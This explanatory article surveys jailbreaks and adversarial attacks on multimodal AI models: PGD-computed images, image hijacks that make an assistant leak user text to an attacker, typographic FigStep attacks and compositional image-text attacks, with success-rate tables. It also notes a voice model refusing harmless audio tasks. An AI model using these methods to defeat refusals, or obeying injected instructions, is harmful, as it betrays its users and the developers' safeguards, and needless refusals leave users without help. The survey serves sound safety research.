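# Jailbreaks and adversarial attacks on multimodal models

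## How models take in images, sound and video, and what counts as an attack

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound or video. Examples include chat assistants that answer questions about photographs, voice assistants, image generators and the models that control some robots. Developers train most of these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions to make a weapon. Researchers have shown that people can use an altered picture, a recording or a few words on a sheet of paper to get around those refusals or make an assistant act against its own user. Although some of these attacks require heavy computation and others only a pen and paper, both kinds exploit the way a model converts pictures and sounds into something a language model can process.

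### One photograph, from pixels to tokens

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images and answers in text. A common open design has three parts: an encoder, which turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a small projection layer, and a language model already trained on text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model built this way, and researchers still experiment on its descendants in 2026.

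When a user uploads a picture of a dog to LLaVA-1.5, one of those descendants, and asks what breed it is, software scales the picture to 336 × 336 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 338,688 numbers. The encoder divides the picture into a grid of 24 × 24 patches and produces one vector per patch, 576 in all, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. Each vector holds 1,024 values, according to the figures in *X-LLaVA* (2024). These values summarise what the patch shows, given the rest of the picture, rather than recording its colours.

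The language model works with longer vectors, of 5,120 values in that version, so the projection layer has to convert them. In the first LLaVA the conversion was a single multiplication by a learned matrix:

H = W · g(X)

Here X is the image, g the encoder, W the matrix and H the row of converted vectors, called visual tokens. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper behind LLaVA-1.5, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network. For text, the model simply splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The 576 visual tokens and the dozen or so text tokens then form one sequence, from which the language model predicts its answer.

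The model's computation does not inherently give a vector from the picture less authority than a vector from the question. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) mentions that some models put markers around the visual tokens to show where the picture begins and ends. Whether a model then gives less weight to instructions between the markers depends on its training. Pictures also give an attacker finer control than text does, because pixels can change by tiny amounts while text can only change by whole tokens. Carlini and colleagues explain that this limit on text makes the usual attack method, a series of many small, calculated improvements, unlikely to work there. The method worked easily on images.

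Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted only the matrix W, using 595,000 image-caption pairs, then adjusted both W and the language model, using 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. They left the encoder unchanged throughout, having taken it from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had published. Other teams also used CLIP's encoder, so an attacker who studies it learns something about many systems.

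Some newer models vary this design. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models, most of which use between 70 and 1,120 tokens to represent an image. The 12-billion-parameter model has no encoder. It cuts the image into patches of 48 × 48 pixels and feeds each one into the language model through a single matrix multiplication. According to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), this model and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling are the first large open models to handle text, sound and images this way. An attacker cannot use a public encoder to attack such a model, but the pixels still reach the language model, and according to the paper's title, these models learn implicit encoders.

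### Sound and video

In older voice assistants, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a language model answers it, and a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. The language model receives only text, so a text filter can check all of its input. Information about tone of voice, music or a second speaker in the background does not reach the model unless the recogniser mistakes those sounds for the user's words.

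A speech-native model processes the sound directly. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how a large model from Alibaba does this. Software converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart that shows the strength of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder then condenses the columns into about one vector per 160 milliseconds. A ten-second question becomes about 62 vectors, which enter the language model much as visual tokens do. The encoder-free Gemma 4 model skips the spectrogram and projects raw 40-millisecond slices of the recording, each containing 640 samples.

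The design is attractive because it lets the way a person speaks influence the answer, but anything else in the recording can influence it too. A text filter can't check the input unless the operator also makes a transcript. The output is easier to guard. In Alibaba's previous model, one component wrote the answer as text and another spoke it, and *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) notes that this separation lets an outside safety filter intervene before the text becomes speech.

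Most models receive video as a series of still frames, often very few, because every frame adds tokens. In the set-up of *Don't Ask the LLM*, Video-LLaVA, an early open model, takes eight frames of 256 tokens each. *Script* (2025) used 64 evenly spaced frames, which came to 10,816 tokens. Qwen3.5-Omni varies its frame rate, writes the time in seconds before each piece of video, and can hold about 400 seconds of high-definition footage at one frame a second. If eight frames cover a two-minute clip evenly, they are about fifteen seconds apart, and the model never receives anything that appears only between them. But if the sampling picks out a single odd frame that a human viewer would hardly notice, that frame can represent a whole second of film.

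### How CLIP, image generators and refusals come about

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, so nobody had to label objects by hand. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the two vectors of every true pair and lowers it for the N² − N false pairings. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step involved more than a billion false pairings. As a by-product, the networks learned to read text in images. Typographic attacks, which use readable words inside an image, depend on this ability.

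Many image generators are diffusion models. Developers train a diffusion model by adding varying amounts of random noise to pictures and having the network predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps until an image remains. Vectors computed from the user's text guide this process; *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) used CLIP's vectors. A developer who wants to keep a subject out of the generated pictures can therefore intervene in the text, the network's weights or the finished picture.

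After its first stage of training, a language model continues any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Most add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kinds they approve of more likely and the kinds they reject less likely. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and no separate mechanism blocks access to dangerous knowledge. Developers can't simply strengthen this tendency, because the model may then refuse harmless requests too. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that OpenAI's speech-native model occasionally refused audio tasks that carried no safety risk.

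### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has computed to make a model fail in a chosen way. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, state the targeted version as an optimisation problem. Given an input X and a model F, find the change δ that brings the output F(X + δ) as close as possible to what the attacker wants, subject to

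‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The number ε, called the perturbation budget, is usually the largest change allowed to any single pixel or sound sample. A small budget keeps the altered photograph looking like the original.

Whether an adversarial input needs to look like the original depends on who is attacking. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user from a malicious third party. A malicious user wants an answer that the developer has forbidden. This is a jailbreak, and the input can look strange because the user doesn't have to fool anyone else. A malicious third party targets an honest user whose model works on material from elsewhere, for example as an email assistant. The third party plants instructions in that material to make the assistant serve someone other than the user, for instance by forwarding the user's messages. This is prompt injection, and the attacker may benefit from making the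 input inconspicuous.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds bad examples to the training data. The goal may be to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

| Attack | Who carries it out | What the attacker needs | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Anyone able to alter an input | The model's weights, a similar model, or many attempts | Depends on the use |
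| Jailbreak | The user | Ordinary access to the model | People outside the conversation, and the developer |
| Prompt injection | A third party | A way to put material in front of the model | The honest user |
| Poisoning | Someone with a hand in the training data | Influence over part of that data | Later users and those their systems affect |

The top row overlaps with the next two. "Adversarial example" describes how an input was made, while "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" describe who uses it against whom, so the same computed image can be used for either a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Carlini and colleagues use "adversarial example" more broadly, to include jailbreak prompts written by hand. The narrower sense is more useful for multimodal models, because computed noise and plain handwriting require different defences.

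An attacker's access to the model matters as much as their motive. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box level for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Anyone can get white-box access to Gemma 4 by downloading it. To attack a closed model, an attacker can compute the attack on an open one, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers. Of 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mix.

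### A sign that gives an order

Suppose a tourist photographs a street and asks an AI assistant to describe it. A sign in the photo tells AI assistants to recommend a particular restaurant, and the assistant does so. If the restaurant's owner put up the sign with assistants in mind, this is a mild form of prompt injection. The owner changed the assistant's answer at the tourist's expense without touching the model, and perhaps without even having an account with its developer. The sign is not an adversarial example in the narrow sense, because nobody computed an input to mislead the model.

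If the tourist painted the sign, and its text is a request the assistant should refuse, the sign is a jailbreak, though it reaches the model by the same route from wall to camera to encoder. If a sign tells pedestrians to keep left and a delivery robot keeps left, that is not an attack, and a robot that ignored all written orders would be a nuisance. A user may also photograph a handwritten shopping list and ask the assistant to act on it, in which case the words in the picture count as the user's own instructions.

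Sorting these cases by the definitions requires knowing who put the words in the picture, for whom, and what the user asked for. A filter that looks only at the image can't have those facts. In one case that is awkward even with them, a user asks the assistant to do whatever a sign says, and the sign, written by a stranger, says to send over the user's contact list. This still counts as prompt injection, because the instruction serves the stranger against the user. But the user did give permission to follow the sign, and deciding how far that permission extends takes judgement, because no definition of attack types settles it.

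### From GPT-4 with vision to the models of 2026

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 with vision in 2022 and gave early access from March 2023. It published its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* on 25 September 2023, as it made image input broadly available. The Stack's *OpenAI faces novel jailbreak risks with GPT-4v image service* reported that the company had tested for image-based jailbreaks before the launch. Academic researchers had also studied image attacks by then. Carlini and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's image input, so they attacked LLaVA and similar open models with images computed for the purpose.

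Outside researchers had a harder time testing voice at first. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which takes in and produces speech directly, in 2024. When *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (2024) was written that June, researchers had no API for audio and the phone app capped requests, so they could run only a small test. Forbidden requests read aloud by a synthetic voice failed, and so did adversarial texts that had worked when typed. The paper judged GPT-4o's audio sufficiently safe, but the test was too limited to support that conclusion, since attacks designed for sound might work where spoken text attacks fail. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI had trained the model to refuse to identify people by their voices, adapted some of its text filters to audio conversations and added a classifier to detect when the model strayed from its approved voices.

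By 2026, models that accept several types of input were common. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) presents an open model for text, images, video and audio. In *Omni2Web*, Han, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested 17 current models on screen recordings with spoken instructions. They matched the input to the media each model supported, so nine models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, received the recording with its sound. The other eight, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, received silent video or frames together with a written transcript. Some newer systems can also generate the kinds of data they take in, and *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) has a separate category for single networks that both understand and produce several kinds of data.

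Attack research is less evenly spread. Of the 65 works in Jain and colleagues' table, 58 involve images or video, only 9 involve audio, and 4 deal with video specifically. The table includes only peer-reviewed work, so it misses the newest preprints, but publication delay alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

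## Images computed to jailbreak a model

In 2023, several research teams used white-box access to open VLMs to compute images that got the models to comply with requests they usually refused. Some look like slightly grainy ordinary photographs, and others look like coloured static.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of these attacks use projected gradient descent, which researchers had already used for years against image classifiers. Suppose an attacker starts with a photograph of a panda and wants the model to produce a particular sentence. The attacker needs a number, called the loss, that falls as the sentence becomes more likely. This is usually the negative logarithm of the sentence's probability. The loss is about 13.8 when the probability is one in a million, and zero when the model is certain to produce the sentence.

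The attacker then repeats four steps:

1. Run the picture through the model and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the language model, the projection layer and the encoder to find the gradient. For every colour value in the picture, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose.
3. Move every colour value slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss.
4. If a value has left its permitted range, move it back to the edge. This is the projection in the method's name.

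In symbols, one round is

x ← Π(x − α · sign(∇L(x)))

where x is the picture, L the loss, ∇L its gradient, α the size of the step and Π the projection. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so with a budget of ε = 16/255 a value that starts at 120 must stay between 104 and 136. The gradient is reliable only close to the current picture, which is why the attacker takes hundreds or thousands of small steps instead of one large one. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Ordinary training uses the same calculation, but to adjust the weights.

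### One picture from 66 sentences

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, used this method on three open VLMs: MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and a version of LLaVA. They wanted a universal attack, a single picture that would work with many different harmful requests. So they didn't choose a request and aim for its answer. They collected 66 derogatory sentences (21 about one gender, 28 about one race and 17 about humanity in general) and searched for a picture that made the model likely to produce them:

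x_adv = arg min Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x), for x in B

Here y₁ to y₆₆ are the sentences, and p(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model assigns to sentence yᵢ after receiving the picture x. B is the set of permitted pictures, which includes every possible picture in the unconstrained version but only those within the budget ε of the panda photograph (‖x − x_panda‖∞ ≤ ε) in the constrained version.

This objective includes no user request. Qi and colleagues added the harmful instructions alongside the image only after it was finished. They expected this to work because of prompt tuning, in which a developer leaves a language model's weights unchanged and adjusts the vectors placed before the user's text until the model does a task well. This can work about as well as retraining the model. MiniGPT-4 turns an image into 32 vectors placed before the user's text, so adjusting the pixels amounts to tuning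 a 32-vector prompt, although the vectors can be changed only through the image encoder. Prompt tuning can also generalise from a few examples. The researchers reasoned that 66 hateful sentences might serve as examples of a general harmful mode, just as a few translated sentences can prompt a model to translate.

They tested this on MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampled ten answers to each, and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful in the way the instruction requested.

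| Input to MiniGPT-4 | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Computed image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Computed image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Computed image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Computed image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
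| Computed text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The columns for disinformation and violence are the most surprising, because the attack generalised to both even though none of the 66 sentences dealt with either. But MiniGPT-4 already complied with half of the requests about violence and crime when given a harmless picture (top row), so its refusals there were weak to begin with. The figures in the last column are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which at ten answers per instruction suggests that the category held only three instructions. That may be why they fluctuate as the budget grows.

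The evidence from the other two models comes from a test of toxic text continuation. Qi and colleagues gave all three VLMs 1,225 opening phrases that tend to draw toxic continuations, and an automatic classifier scored what the models wrote. At the most effective budget for each model, the share of toxic continuations rose from 34.8% to 67.2% on MiniGPT-4, from 34.2% to 61.3% on InstructBLIP and from 9.2% to 52.3% on LLaVA. LLaVA's language model, LLaMA-2-Chat, had the most thorough refusal training of the three, and the attack raised its score the most. However, the test doesn't measure whether a model answers forbidden requests, and a test of hateful language favors an image computed from hateful sentences. When MiniGPT-4 was given 1,000 red-teaming prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of its answers with a harmless image and at most 24.7% with a computed one.

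The researchers also searched for 32 tokens of text that minimised the same loss on the same sentences. The search took about 12 times as much computation but left the loss higher than even the most tightly constrained image did. The resulting text roughly doubled compliance with requests for identity attacks, but cut compliance on violence and crime from 50.1% to 24.0%. On the toxic phrases it scored 54.8%, slightly above the 53.6% of the image at ε = 16/255. Qi and colleagues warned that better search methods for text might narrow the gap.

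### Choosing the first words, and a test of weak attacks

Carlini and colleagues set a narrower goal. They computed an image that made the model likely to begin its answer with a chosen toxic phrase, expecting it to continue in the same way. The attack succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. It needed an average distortion, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, of 0.86 on LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 on the others. They describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, although these averages differ by a factor of three to five. They leave open why models with similar designs differed.

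An answer counted as a success if the toxic phrase appeared anywhere in it, so a 100% success rate is less alarming than it sounds. When the researchers used an image to get advice on getting away with murdering a neighbour, the model complied, but its advice was basic, starting with finding out where the neighbour lived. The researchers attributed this to the model's limited ability and expected a better model to give more harmful advice.

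The same team tried two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4. With up to 30 tokens to alter, the better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time. That could mean that Vicuna's training had made it robust to adversarial text, or that the attacks were poor. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles with known solutions. For example, the small language model GPT-2 almost always predicts "Obama" after the word "Barack", but it may predict a closing bracket if the text before "Barack" ends with an opening bracket. The researchers tried up to a million preceding texts per puzzle and found some that produced rare outputs like this one. Then they had the two attacks look for any text of the same length that would produce the same output.

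ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Every puzzle had a solution, so the failures were due to weaknesses in the attacks. Because the puzzles used harmless words and an old model without refusal training, the results don't show that a text jailbreak for Vicuna existed, but they do show that Vicuna's resistance to ARCA and GBDA was poor evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger text attack would succeed.

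### Image hijacks

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, studied how a third party could use a computed image against a hypothetical assistant that browses the web and sends email for its user. They attacked a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, adding up the loss over thousands of ordinary instructions so that a single image would force the same behaviour whatever the user asked.

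One kind of hijack made the model answer every question with a fixed sentence directing the user to the attacker's website. Another made it repeat the user's text inside a command to email that text to the attacker. The researchers tested both on 1,000 new instructions, and counted the website attack as a success only if the output matched the chosen sentence exactly. A third kind was a jailbreak, which they judged by hand on 100 harmful requests. They also ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a stronger text attack that appeared shortly after the first image jailbreaks.

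| Input to LLaVA | Fixed sentence (%) | Leaked user text (%) | Jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hijack, ε = 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Hijack, ε = 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| Hijack, ε = 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 |
| Hijack, ε = 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Hijack, no limit | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| GCG text | 13.5 | 0 | 82 |

Attacks almost never succeed when each pixel can change by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, but their success rate is close to its maximum when the limit is 4. Changes this small are hard to see. An attacker who controls only part of what the model sees, such as an advertisement on a web page, can also succeed. A square in a fixed position covering 7% of the pixels made the model produce the attacker's chosen sentence 95% of the time. When the square's position varied at random, the researchers needed a square covering 51%.

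A fourth hijack was meant to change what the model treated as true. Bailey and colleagues first looked for an image whose vectors resembled those of a written instruction, but couldn't get them close enough for the attack to work. They then recorded the probabilities the model gave to each word when given the false statement that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, and computed an image that produced similar probabilities without the statement. When asked which river runs past the tower, the hijacked model answered the Tiber. With no limit on changes to the pixels, 85% of the answers to 20 test questions matched the false location. At ε = 16/255 only 10% did, so this hijack, unlike the others, needs changes that a person would notice. None of the fixed-sentence hijacks worked on models other than those they were computed for.

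### The argument from a continuous channel

From results like these, Qi, Carlini and their colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that image input makes a model trained to refuse easier to attack. The argument rests on four claims:

- Pixels vary continuously, while text changes by whole tokens.
- Gradients reach the pixels, so an attacker can calculate improvements.
- The number of possible pictures is enormous.
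- Refusal training used text and did not cover pictures.

Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so pixels are not strictly continuous, but this makes little practical difference. Bailey and colleagues rounded their finished hijacks to whole numbers and still reached a 100% success rate. The attacker needs steps small enough that thousands of them can add up, and one level of brightness is small enough. A picture can also produce vectors that match no token.

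An attacker who has the weights of any VLM can compute gradients for an image's pixels. This should be true of encoder-free models too. The attacker can also compute gradients for the vectors of text tokens, which GCG uses to pick promising substitutions. Text attacks are slower, though, because the attacker can move a pixel in the direction the gradient indicates but has to replace a token with another token, which may lie in a quite different direction. Against a closed model, the attacker has no gradients for either images or text.

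The number of possible inputs is the weakest part of the argument. Qi and colleagues calculated that a picture of 224 × 224 pixels can take about 10^362507 forms, against 10^128 for a text of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Both sets are far too large to search exhaustively, and their sizes don't show how many of the inputs would defeat a refusal. The comparison also depends on the choice of 32 words, which is the number of vectors MiniGPT-4 uses for a picture. A text of about 90,600 words would match the picture's count. Bailey and colleagues' results cast more direct doubt on the argument. At ε = 2/255, each colour value can take up to five levels, which allows up to about 10^105,000 versions of a single picture of that size, but their search found none that made the model produce the chosen sentence. Doubling ε raised success to 94%, which suggests that what matters is how far the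 pixels can move the model's internal vectors.

The claim about refusal training fits the models of 2023 well. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP contain Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so everything they had learned about refusing came from text. But the claim explains less than it seems to, because GCG jailbroke LLaVA in 82% of cases through the text channel, which refusal training did cover. Results from image classifiers trained specifically to resist computed images are also discouraging. Bailey and colleagues point out that the best accuracy under attack on one standard set of small pictures rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023. Adding pictures to refusal training may well help against ordinary harmful pictures but still leave a model open to computed ones.

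GCG's 82% on jailbreaks is ten points below the best image result, a modest gap on 100 test requests, and well above the 64% of the unconstrained image. (Bailey and colleagues suspected that the unconstrained image had overfitted, so that the model gave the compliant opening and then no real answer.) Carlini and colleagues' conjecture about text held up. Images kept a large lead only where the attacker wanted exact control over the output, as with the fixed sentence. The case that images are especially dangerous is therefore stronger for prompt injection, where an attacker may need the assistant to issue one precise command, than for jailbreaks, where any helpful answer is enough.

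### White-box attacks on later models

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, repeated Qi and colleagues' original attack on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from 2024, with full access to its weights. The attack did not increase compliance on any of three benchmarks. On SafeBench, the model complied with 58 of 315 harmful requests (18.41%) when there was no attack and with 3 (0.95%) when it received the computed image. The image made no difference on a second benchmark and reduced compliance on a third. This is possibly because the objective contains only hateful sentences, so an image can make those sentences more likely without making the model more likely to answer a question about something else.

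Other attacks on the same model worked. One that computes an image and text together reached 97.78% on SafeBench. Cui and colleagues' own method, which rewards answers close in meaning to a compliant one rather than requiring exact words, reached 81.59%. The method also words the request to encourage a compliant opening, but the same wording without the image reached only 15.87%, so most of the method's success on this model depended on the image.

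*Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025) describes a 2025 competition entry in which wording played a larger part. The full attack succeeded on 91.6% of 350 harmful prompts with Qwen-VL and 98.9% with InternVL-2, both released before 2025. In separate tests, optimisation alone reached 72.8%, and disguising the request in words, without optimisation, reached 64.6%. A combined attack's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how much the computed image contributes, unless the researchers also report how often the wording succeeds without it.

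Some of the evidence on models released in 2025 concerns wrong descriptions rather than jailbreaks. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), researchers computed images that looked unchanged to a person but led a model to describe, for instance, a military tank as an ambulance. With larger pixel changes, they succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small model from IBM. Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted small changes but became steadily more vulnerable as the changes grew. These results show that computed pixels can still steer the language model, though an attacker who can change what a model reports seeing can't necessarily change what it refuses. Cui and colleagues jailbroke several 2025 models, including a larger Qwen2.5-VL, but they computed the images on Qwen2-VL, so their results measure how well the attack transfers between models.

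Phi-3.5-Vision, a Microsoft model from 2024, gave the attacker's chosen description only about 2% of the time at every budget. Some feature of the model may protect it, so the paper suggests studying its architecture. But the attack may also have been too weak, since Vicuna's 8% in 2023 looked like robustness too until researchers found a better text attack. It would take a different attack on Phi-3.5-Vision to tell whether the model is robust.

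## Requests written inside pictures or split between picture and text

Typographic and compositional attacks are easy to understand at a glance, unlike computed images, whose effect on a model a person can't predict by looking at them. A typographic attack puts readable words inside an image. A compositional attack divides a request between image and text, so that its harmful meaning appears only when the model combines them. Neither needs gradients or the model's weights, so anyone who can upload a picture can try one.

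In 2021, Goh and colleagues stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP classifies a picture by picking, from a list of labels the user writes, the one whose text vector is closest to the picture's vector. The encoder condenses the fruit and the writing into one vector, and here the writing influenced it more. This produced only a wrong label, but once developers connected encoders like CLIP's to language models that follow instructions, the same ability to recognize text allowed a picture to carry a whole request from the user or a third party.

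### Whole requests as pictures

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) rewrote forbidden questions as list titles. They put each title in a picture above empty list items and typed a neutral request to fill in the list. They expected the typed text to seem harmless, and the list format to lead the model to complete a task instead of deciding whether to answer a question.

They tested six open VLMs on 500 questions that GPT-4 had written about ten forbidden topics. They tried each question five times and counted the attack as successful if people judged at least one answer to be forbidden.

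| Model | Question typed (%) | FigStep (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 57.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 45.4 | 88.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2-Chat | 23.8 | 82.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 7B | 50.6 | 68.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 13B | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| CogVLM | 8.2 | 87.0 |
| Average | 44.8 | 82.5 |

The largest gain, on CogVLM, is misleading. Gong and colleagues noticed that this model rarely refused typed questions, but handled text without a picture so badly that it often replied that the image contained no such information. Without CogVLM, the average gain falls from 38 percentage points to 29. The result for MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2-Chat is better evidence. This model often gave professional advice even when the question was typed, but on the seven of ten topics that don't concern such advice, the attack's success rate rose from 5.1% to 76.9%.

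A smaller test on 50 questions compared FigStep with the same words typed as text. The typed version succeeded on 60% of questions with LLaVA-1.5 and 30% with MiniGPT-4, while FigStep succeeded on 92% and 90%. Putting the original question in a picture and asking the model to answer it succeeded on only 0% and 26%. The attack therefore depended on both the picture and the list format.

Defences against computed images don't transfer easily to pictures of text, because large letters remain readable after treatment that would ruin a computed pattern of pixels. Heavy random noise lowered FigStep's success rate on MiniGPT-4 only from 90% to 86%, and didn't lower it at all on LLaVA-1.5. Text-recognition software found the words in 89% of the pictures, but LLaMA-2-Chat flagged only 40% of the extracted text as harmful. Against GPT-4 with vision, which had a text-recognition check from OpenAI, FigStep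 succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 18% for typed questions. When Gong and colleagues split the key phrase among several pictures, none of which contained a suspicious word, the success rate rose to 70%. On GPT-4o, the rates were 28% for typed questions, 48% for FigStep and 62% for the split version.

*MM-SafetyBench* (2023) introduced a related attack that moves only the key phrase of a question into the picture. The typed text tells the model to find the missing phrase there. According to *SGM* (2025), the benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, each with three pictures: an AI-generated illustration of the phrase, the phrase in writing, and both together. For questions about fraud, LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers 9.2% of the time with text alone, 20.1% with the illustration, 72.7% with the writing and 66.9% with both. In this scenario, the written phrase raised the rate far more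 than the illustration did, and combining the two did not raise it further. The other scenarios include financial advice and health consultation, where an answer may be harmless, so an average over all 13 would be hard to interpret.

Both attacks have since become weaker against most leading models. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reran them on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with up to five attempts per request. FigStep succeeded on 3.8% of requests with GPT-5.2 and 10.1% with two Gemini models, but still succeeded on 45.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% with Qwen3-VL-235B. The success rate of the combined pictures from *MM-SafetyBench* ranged from 6.1% on GPT-5.2 to 60.8% on Qwen3-VL-32B.

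### The same request in seven languages

If refusals depend on the kind of input a model was trained on, a picture might have a larger effect when the language is unfamiliar. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, translated harmful prompts into six languages and sent each version as typed text and as a plain picture of the text. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, first for typed text and then for pictures, averaged over three samples of 140 prompts.

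| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 → 5 | 11 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Spanish | 1 → 10 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| French | 1 → 13 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 4 |
| German | 2 → 19 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 7 |
| Czech | 1 → 15 | 4 → 19 | 2 → 22 |
| Valencian | 1 → 32 | 3 → 6 | 5 → 16 |
| Slovenian | 2 → 21 | 5 → 22 | 9 → 29 |

The average increase was largest in Slovenian, Czech and Valencian, for which training data are scarcer. In English the three changes roughly cancelled out, because Llama 4 Scout gave fewer harmful answers to pictures than to text. The pattern has exceptions; for example, GPT-4.1 mini's increase was larger in German than in Czech.

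On GPT-4.1 mini, switching to Slovenian or using pictures had little effect alone. Typed requests in Slovenian produced harmful answers 2% of the time and English pictures 5%, but Slovenian pictures did so 21% of the time. A safety test that varies one factor at a time would miss most of this increase. Adding a familiar text jailbreak to the pictures didn't help the attacker much, and in Valencian it lowered the model's rate of harmful answers from 32% to 21%. Derner and Batistič relied on machine translation and a single AI judge, GPT-4o, and checked only some of the translations and judgments by hand. Clumsy translations could have raised or lowered the figures for smaller languages.

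### Half in the picture, half in the text

Typographic attacks leave the evidence in plain sight, and a sufficiently good text reader and classifier should find it. Compositional attacks are harder to screen for. Consider two pictures and two questions:

| | "How do I make this?" | "Which museum would display this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cake | Harmless | Harmless |
| Picture of a grenade | Harmful | Harmless |

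Suppose two questions and two pictures can be paired in four ways, and only one pair is harmful. One filter checks only the question, another checks only the picture, and either can block the request. To let the three harmless pairs through, the filters have to allow both questions and both pictures, so they also let the harmful pair through. Making either filter stricter blocks harmless pairs, so only a check on the whole pair can separate the cases. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) introduces a benchmark of such harmful pairs, each half of which is benign alone, along with a second set that tests whether models are overly cautious.

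Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2024), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, went further and disguised the dangerous picture. They started with an image that looked harmless and changed its pixels until the encoder gave it nearly the same vectors as a chosen harmful target:

x_adv = arg min ‖H − I(x)‖₂

Here H stands for the target's vectors and I(x) for the encoder's output given picture x. The language model receives the picture only as the encoder's output, so it treats the disguised picture much like the target. The picture then gives meaning to a vague typed question about "these objects". This attack is both compositional and computed, but its gradients run only through the encoder, so an attacker who has the encoder doesn't need the language model.

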